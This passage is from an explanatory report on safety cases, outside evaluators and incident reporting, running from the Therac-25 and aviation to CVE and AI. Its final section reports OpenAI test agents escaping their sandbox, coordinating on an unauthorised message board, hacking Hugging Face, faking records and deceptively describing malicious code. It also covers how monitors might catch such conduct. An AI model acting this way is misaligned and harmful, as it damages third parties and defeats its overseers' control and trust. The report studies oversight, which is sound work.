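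Another reader suggested specifying only the outcomes that must not happen, following Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher who described the overheated reactor. If lightning would destroy a machine, its designers can require that it never be outdoors in a thunderstorm, without describing everything else it may do. Byrnes had already considered a similar idea, a list of prohibitions. He argued that a clever agent would find loopholes in the wording of a long list, and that an agent that reliably followed the list's intent would need only one line telling it not to do bad things.

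Byrnes's answer is strong against prohibitions that depend on the agent's obedience, but weaker against permissions enforced by separate software. However, such permissions work best on agents with narrow jobs, and Byrnes is worried about companies giving agents very broad jobs.

Bloomfield and Rushby also see difficulties for today's models. Steps 6 and 7 are hard for any trained model because it is opaque, and steps 1 to 5 are also hard for a general-purpose model because its uses are unpredictable. They conclude that the companies building products on a model must do steps 1 to 5, and that the model's developer should ask which general claims about it would help those companies most. For example, a hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters can work out that leaving out a drug allergy would be dangerous and require a doctor to check for this. The developer could tell the hospital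 how often the model omits facts from the records it summarises. Achiam's specifications could work well at that level, even if Byrnes is right about agents that run companies.

### Safety cases and reviewers at AI companies

AI developers have begun to write documents like safety cases. OpenAI has published a proposal for using them in training, and Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the danger from its models is low. METR (2026) gave part of Anthropic's February report the kind of scrutiny that the Nimrod safety case lacked. It reviewed the section on models automating research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

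Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that reviewers have much to verify yet. She argues that companies do not make structured, standard safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An aviation reviewer can check whether an autopilot keeps within its altitude range, but a reviewer of an AI model must often first decide what to measure.

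Reviewers have at least moved closer to AI development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In aviation, people check the work during development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge.

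Anthropic acted on this in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work on Anthropic's premises with company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

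METR has already published an unwelcome finding. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know how much is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence showed.

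Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports, which is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But it has agreed each time that the overall risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if it told Anthropic that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

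OpenAI's scheme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month placement of six people at OpenAI, who are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

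The terms limit what the assessors can learn from employees and report. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if someone OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. However, OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when the company has refused to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,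 and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The history of the 737 MAX suggests that these restrictions matter. People at Boeing knew about the ten-second simulator result, and an outsider could most easily have learned of it by talking to them or reading their messages. The checkers who could approve Boeing's work on the government's behalf worked for Boeing. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI work for other organisations, but they are there by invitation and cannot stop a release.

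### Laws and proposals

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives outside assessors official recognition but little power (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028, a state agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations must be free of the developer's control, but the developer may pay them at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

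Companies normally pay for their own financial audits, but a developer that can choose its assessor can also avoid strict ones. Public criteria and the agency's power to withdraw a designation may help. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a state commission to publish minimum standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law firm Pillsbury had also said that an earlier version might give certified developers a legal defence, which would have encouraged developers to take part but also to look for the easiest certificate. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association objected that California was setting up its own system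 before national and international standards were ready.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal comes closest to aviation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) summarises it as a regime like the FAA's, in which the government would test models and could block or reverse the release of any that failed. A few days earlier, OpenAI had proposed compulsory government evaluation, but its evaluator could not block a model's release, and the developer could proceed if the evaluation missed a deadline. OpenAI also wanted yearly audits by outside firms. Khan points out that these would check whether a company had followed its own framework, not whether its published report was complete. Anthropic's version would give the evaluator more independence than any arrangement now in force, because the company could not dismiss it.

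A government evaluator would still need to know what to test. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, and that OpenAI's plan would have the government develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. She suggests that the government could instead acquire the expertise and access itself, since only about five companies build the most advanced models. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the developers' engineers to say which dangers mattered, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's judgement of how quickly a pilot would react.

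## How did computing learn to report its failures?

Some people at Boeing knew that a test pilot had been dangerously slow to respond in a simulator, but the FAA did not. A reporting system should get such knowledge to the people who can act on it. It has to cover incidents, in which a system causes harm or acts outside its permitted bounds, and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Computing had no such system in June 1985, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave a patient in Georgia a massive overdose. Five more overdoses followed over the next 19 months, partly because hospitals did not know about one another's accidents.

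### The Therac-25

Leveson and Turner pieced together *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25 and installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. The machine treated shallow tumours with a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the area. For deeper tumours, it used a beam about a hundred times as strong and placed a metal target in its path to turn the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it could kill the patient.

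The earlier Therac-20 had interlocks, which were separate circuits and mechanical devices that kept the beam off if the equipment was in the wrong state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One programmer had written that software over several years, adapting code from an older machine and leaving very little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

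In March 1983 AECL analysed what could go wrong with the machine. It left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and apparently considered only hardware failures in the computer. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but justified neither figure. If the first was a probability per treatment, it would take about 300 billion treatments without an error to support it under the 3/n rule.

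A typical treatment delivers a radiation dose of about 200 rads. The estimates below are rough because hospitals that later reproduced the faults measured very different doses.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
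| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Needed skin grafts; survived with minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Became paralysed; died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

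### Two software faults

In both Tyler accidents, the operator had typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. This was an easy slip, because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key until she was back at the bottom of the form. Leveson and Turner explain what the program did:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the form, the program treated the prescription as complete and chose the settings for X-rays.
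2. It then spent about eight seconds setting the machine's magnets. It should have checked for corrections throughout, but because of a mistake in the code it checked only during the first part.
3. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the form within those eight seconds, so this part of the program missed the change.
4. Another part, running at the same time, used the corrected letter and turned the turntable to the position for electrons, which had no target.
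5. No part of the program compared the two settings. The screen showed the right prescription and the words "beam ready".

In the March accident, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It showed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the strong beam had overwhelmed its sensors. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed a key to continue, as she normally did. The patient was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

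AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the April accident, the operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until he could produce the malfunction at will. An AECL engineer still could not do it until Hager told him to type faster. The design had encouraged fast typing. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, says operators had complained that entering a treatment took too long, so before installing the first machine AECL let them copy values by pressing the return key.

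The Therac-20 contained the same bug as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, which triggered the bug, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off. The two machines differed in other ways, but this is good evidence that the protective circuits mattered.

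A different fault caused the 1987 accident at Yakima. During setup, one routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter was a single byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments, while the turntable was still in position for the light used to line up the patient. The program skipped the check and turned on the full beam. AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding to it.

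Leveson and Turner thought both bugs mattered less than a design in which one software error could be fatal. They could not establish which errors had caused the first three accidents, although the Hamilton accident resembled the later one at Yakima. Many engineers kept the same confidence in software. Thirty years later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that where hardware backups were still used, software often controlled them.

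### Who told whom

In Marietta, the patient said the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, called AECL to ask whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, its engineers called back and said it could not. The patient sued in November 1985. AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it first received the lawsuit in March 1986, but according to an FDA memo, it was officially notified in November 1985. AECL did not investigate when the suit began.

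The Hamilton clinic informed AECL, which sent an engineer, and regulators in both countries learned of the problem. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It redesigned the mechanism and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). AECL also wrote to four American users asking them to check the turntable by eye, but did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

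Canada's regulator wanted the machine to shut down completely after certain dose errors, so that operators could not press a key and continue. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. The regulator and a consultant hired by the clinic also recommended an independent sensor for the turntable, but AECL did not install one at the time.

When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns, the staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They wrote to AECL in January 1986. AECL replied with two pages of reasons why the machine could not be responsible, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The hospital's physicist later wrote that the promised improvement in safety had persuaded the staff not to suspect the machine. After the first Tyler accident, Hager asked AECL whether it knew of any other overdoses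 and, by his account, its representatives said no. They suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the Tyler hospital returned the machine to use four days before its second overdose.

The FDA had limited power to prevent any of this. To sell the Therac-25, AECL had only to show that it was substantially equivalent to a machine already on the market. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History*, the agency had required manufacturers since December 1984 to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, so the rule was in force before the first overdose. But hospitals had no such duty, and AECL kept concluding that its machine was not at fault. The FDA first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department.

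The FDA could do much more once it knew about the accidents. In May 1986 it declared the Therac-25 defective, which required AECL, the manufacturer, to notify every owner and get approval for a plan to correct the defect. AECL had already written to hospitals telling them to remove the key that moved the cursor up and to tape over its contacts. The FDA rejected that letter because it described neither the defect nor the danger, and made AECL send another.

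The plan went through five revisions. The second Yakima accident happened before AECL had installed any of the changes, which one of its managers said would have prevented the accident. In February 1987 American and Canadian officials had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final plan, in July, included the turntable sensor and a separate circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. AECL also did a new safety analysis. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, it treated any combination of software faults as a single event, so it did not assume that other software would stop a problem that software had started.

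By then the hospitals had formed a user group. At its first meeting, members complained that AECL gave them incomplete information, and AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours. In March 1987 the users, AECL and regulators met and agreed on the necessary changes in one day. Leveson and Turner credit the users with finding the problems and forcing AECL to respond.

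Unreported failures were common with other medical devices too. According to *Medical Devices*, an FDA document, a 1986 General Accounting Office study found that hospitals reported less than 1 percent of their device problems to the FDA and were less likely to report the more serious ones. Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which required hospitals to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. *New Law Requires Hospitals to Report Device-Related Injuries and Deaths* (Cooper, 1991) explained that the requirement would take effect in November 1991, whether or not the FDA had finished its regulations.

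The law applied only when the evidence reasonably suggested that a device had probably contributed to the harm. Even under this law, the staff at Marietta and Yakima might have reported nothing in 1985, because the manufacturer had assured them that an overdose was impossible. They needed to know about similar cases elsewhere before they could judge whether their own were worth reporting.

### RISKS

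Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, started an open collection of such cases in August 1985, two months after the Marietta accident. The collection, called RISKS, was an electronic newsletter sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. Anyone could send Neumann an account of a computer failure or a comment on an earlier one. He chose what to publish, and readers argued about the causes in later issues. RISKS covered bank errors, railway signals, elections and medical devices, so an engineer in one industry could learn from mistakes made in another.

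This openness made the evidence uneven. Many contributions began with a newspaper story, and nobody had the authority to question the company involved or inspect its code. Readers could not work out how often anything failed, because contributors sent in whatever they had noticed and found interesting. RISKS was still useful to researchers, and MacKenzie drew on it for the count of computer-related deaths that Hoare later cited. But people with the most to lose from speaking openly, such as AECL's staff, had little reason to contribute.

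### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation had dealt with that problem ten years earlier. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks before because of an identical misunderstanding. The crew told their company, which had no system for warning other airlines.

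The FAA invited confidential reports in 1975, but soon decided that people would be more willing to report to an organisation that could not punish them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with FAA funding. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened on a form with a removable strip for the sender's name and address. Two experts read each report within three days, and NASA may telephone the sender for more detail. It then returns the strip as a receipt, keeps no copy, and removes anything else that could identify the people or companies involved. NASA sends urgent warnings to those who can act on them and puts reports in a public database.

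The receipt can save the sender from a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still record a violation. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unfit for the job. The sender must also have had no other violation in the previous five years, and must have reported within ten days of the event or of learning about it. Reports about accidents and crimes go to the authorities with the names attached.

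By 2021, the system had issued more than 6,800 alerts and notices, and twelve other countries had similar systems. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a sender's confidentiality. These are good signs that people use and trust the system, but they do not show how many accidents it has prevented. No one can calculate the rate of near misses from voluntary reports, because an increase may mean only that more people are reporting. Hooey quotes Charles Billings, who helped found the system, as saying that its value comes from studying the stories carefully, not from counting events.

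A database like this could have helped the Yakima staff, who were trying to explain an unusual burn. But copying the system for software in general would have been difficult. Pilots had licences to protect and a regulator that could offer them leniency. Most programmers had neither, and their employers could treat the details of a failure as trade secrets.

### From the Morris worm to CVE

Computer security began to develop a reporting system after an emergency that nobody could keep secret. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the internet. One of its methods exploited a program called finger, which set aside 512 bytes for a request but did not check the request's length. The worm could take control of a machine by sending a longer request. Rust prevents this kind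 of flaw. The worm often copied itself onto machines that already had it, until they were too busy to do anything else. By a rough guess, it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

Administrators had nobody obvious to call. Many disconnected their machines to protect them, which also blocked emails explaining how to stop the worm. A friend of Morris's posted instructions that night, but few people received them in time. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded a permanent contact point, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), at the Software Engineering Institute, which had been developing the maturity ratings for contractors.

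CERT collected reports of flaws, passed them privately to manufacturers and usually published a warning once a fix was ready. Critics complained that this let manufacturers delay for as long as they liked. From 1993, members of the Bugtraq mailing list often published full details of flaws, sometimes with working attacks. This put pressure on manufacturers, but it also helped criminals.

Coordinated disclosure emerged as a compromise. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and agrees to wait while it prepares a fix. If too much time passes, the researcher publishes anyway. In 2000 CERT adopted a normal limit of 45 days, and Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, later chose 90. A fixed limit gives users some time to protect themselves without letting a manufacturer keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

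People also needed to know when they were talking about the same flaw. In the 1990s, each security product had its own names for flaws, so a customer with two scanners could not easily tell whether both had found the same one. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, started a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), with 321 entries. Each entry has a number, a short description and references. MITRE now shares the work of assigning numbers with hundreds of companies and other organisations.

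CVE-2014-0160 is the number assigned to Heartbleed, a flaw in software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A computer could send another a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The other computer would return the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which might include passwords. A Google engineer and a Finnish security company found the flaw independently. Because the flaw had a single number, administrators could match warnings to fixes and check which of their machines were still exposed.

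### Why security did better

The CVE list works partly because a security flaw is relatively easy to count. It is a mistake in a particular product, and it exists whether or not it has hurt anyone. Two researchers can agree that they have found the same one. An accident is harder to define. At Hamilton, the operator tried the treatment several times after the first error, and the causes may have included the software, the missing interlock and her long experience of pauses that proved harmless. People who collect reports of AI incidents now have the same difficulty.

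A common unit also makes comparisons possible. Google needed a consistent way of counting memory-safety flaws to show that Rust reduced them in Android. The counts can still mislead, because a trivial flaw counts as much as a disastrous one, and the total rises when people search harder.

Outsiders also find many of the flaws. Anyone can buy a phone or download a program and examine it. Those who find flaws may gain a reputation, a job or a payment from the manufacturer, called a bug bounty. Few people outside a hospital could examine a Therac-25, and AECL refused to show even its users the code. Hager succeeded because he had the machine, an operator with a good memory and the determination to keep trying after the manufacturer had given up.

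Attackers give manufacturers a reason to fix security flaws quickly. A manufacturer that ignores a rare accident may not see another for years, and can persuade itself that the first had a different cause. But criminals may exploit a published security flaw within days if the manufacturer ignores it, so the threat of publication puts much more pressure on the manufacturer than a complaint from a hospital does.

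Aviation built a good reporting system without attackers, relying instead on a regulator that could pay for the system and waive penalties. Most software had no such regulator, so security depended on people who could find flaws without the manufacturer's help and make it damaging for the manufacturer to stay silent.

Better reporting did not always lead to better software. In *Security Mindset*, a security tester with more than twenty years' experience describes finding the same weakness in one organisation's website every year, because its programmers blocked the exact attacks in the latest report instead of correcting the underlying mistake. The tester also thought that companies rarely faced consequences in proportion to the damage. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data thefts in history, but its share price soon recovered.

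### A hundred thousand flaws

The CVE list is growing very fast. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. A rival count the next morning was 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. This work is widely spread, and VulnCheck credited Anthropic, which runs a large programme of this kind, with only 442 entries by 9 November.

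Many of these flaws are old ones that nobody had looked for hard enough, so the doubling does not mean that software became twice as dangerous in a year. But VulnCheck finds that the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws has doubled too. Defenders also have to find those 1,400 or so among about 100,000. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises them not to rely on severity scores alone, but to consider whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed, and how much the business depends on it.

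The list's funding is also fragile. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run the programme would expire the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. Security companies around the world had built their products on the numbers, but one American agency paid to keep them consistent. Some members of the programme's board announced a foundation to make it more independent.

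### Investigations and compulsory reports

A CVE entry identifies a flaw, but it does not explain why an organisation failed to prevent or correct it. The United States created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate such failures, loosely modelling it on the body that investigates air crashes. Its members were government officials and experts from private companies.

Its most forceful report, in 2024, concerned hackers linked to China who had broken into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including those of senior American officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and described failings that a list of software flaws could not have shown. It blamed a series of mistakes at Microsoft, called the company's security culture inadequate and criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months.

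The board was weaker than its model, the permanent agency established by law to investigate air crashes. It was created by executive order, could not compel witnesses to give evidence, and had no large permanent staff of investigators. Some of its members worked for companies with an interest in the results. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this one. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies, and never finished the investigation.

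The European Union has made some reporting compulsory. Until now, companies' decisions about disclosing flaws have mostly been voluntary, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, point out. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

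| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available | Within a month |

*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes how a manufacturer reports a vulnerability once, through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national response team, which passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. ENISA normally gets a copy at once, though in exceptional cases it may receive only part of the information. The manufacturer must still choose the right national team, generally the one in the EU country where it has its main establishment.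 If it picks the wrong one, its report may be invalid and it will have to file again.

The law avoids one weakness of the 1984 rule for medical devices, because a manufacturer must send the first warning before it has worked out the cause. But it still depends on the manufacturer recognising that an attack has happened. It also covers only security, so it would not apply to a payroll program that miscalculates overtime. Most of the 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 would not trigger a report either, since nobody is known to have exploited them. ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports of near misses later, but its website did not accept them when it opened.

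## Do AI developers report and investigate their failures?

The EU's deadlines start when a manufacturer learns of an event, which may be well after it happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI then published far more than California law required. But it decided what outside investigators could examine, and some of its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

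### What OpenAI knew, and when

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what they could do. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some concluded that Hugging Face might have something useful. They gained nothing from this, because they were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

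The dates below come from that account and from OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the hacking test, where agents were exchanging messages; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
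| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
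| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports |

The decision of 27 June matters most. Two weeks before the intrusion, staff had traced the activity to the right test and knew that the agents were communicating. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. As at Boeing, the people who could have acted lacked information that their colleagues had.

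The on-call staff may have had no clear rule to follow, since models often look for shortcuts in tests. OpenAI has now written a rule that responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a very serious alert is false. It is also defining severity levels and deciding who may stop or restart a run.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which checks the reasoning that agents write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. The company already had such monitors in July but did not run them on this test. The claim is plausible, but by the time OpenAI made it, the company had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. The claim is therefore better evidence that OpenAI would catch a repeat of this incident than that it would catch a new kind.

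### The outside inquiry

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's technical report was 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report was 91. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for six days.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 records of individual agents for it, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. In total, they received about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they talked at some length with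 nine researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves or run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had locked away. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them had used the message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. At least 7 percent of the records contained actions that an agent had faked, though as far as the investigators could tell, this happened only in small experiments.

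Many of the records were millions of words or parts of words long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that these reading agents made errors the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. METR could not rule out that the reading agents had lied.

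OpenAI also limited the inquiry's scope. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records dated from 7 July or later, so the inquiry mainly covered a single week. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. METR could describe these terms freely, but OpenAI could redact anything else not already public. METR says that, apart from the redactions it identifies, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

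Critics thought the terms excluded the main question. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the investigators had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's failures as an organisation. He said it was still unclear what the company had known and when. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes.

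METR describes the inquiry much more favorably, calling OpenAI very forthcoming and the exercise an excellent precedent. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI shared plenty of evidence about its agents but did not open its managers' decisions to examination. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs. The public knows about late May and 27 June only from OpenAI, which deserves credit for publishing facts that embarrass it, but nobody outside the company has checked them. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover confirming its claims.

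METR also discloses that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have had to weigh that concern.

### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident in the statute require that harm has already happened: a death or injury because a model was stolen or altered, a death or injury because the developer lost control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law uses "catastrophic" only for harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event, and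 the intrusion at Hugging Face was far below that scale.

The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is debatable, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking of assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI, and METR found that agents had faked parts of their own records. But a regulator would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

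On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold". METR had not yet published its findings about faked records. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

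Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill and now wants SB 53 strengthened. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the hack, and that investigation does not depend on the reporting rule.

### What other rules would have done

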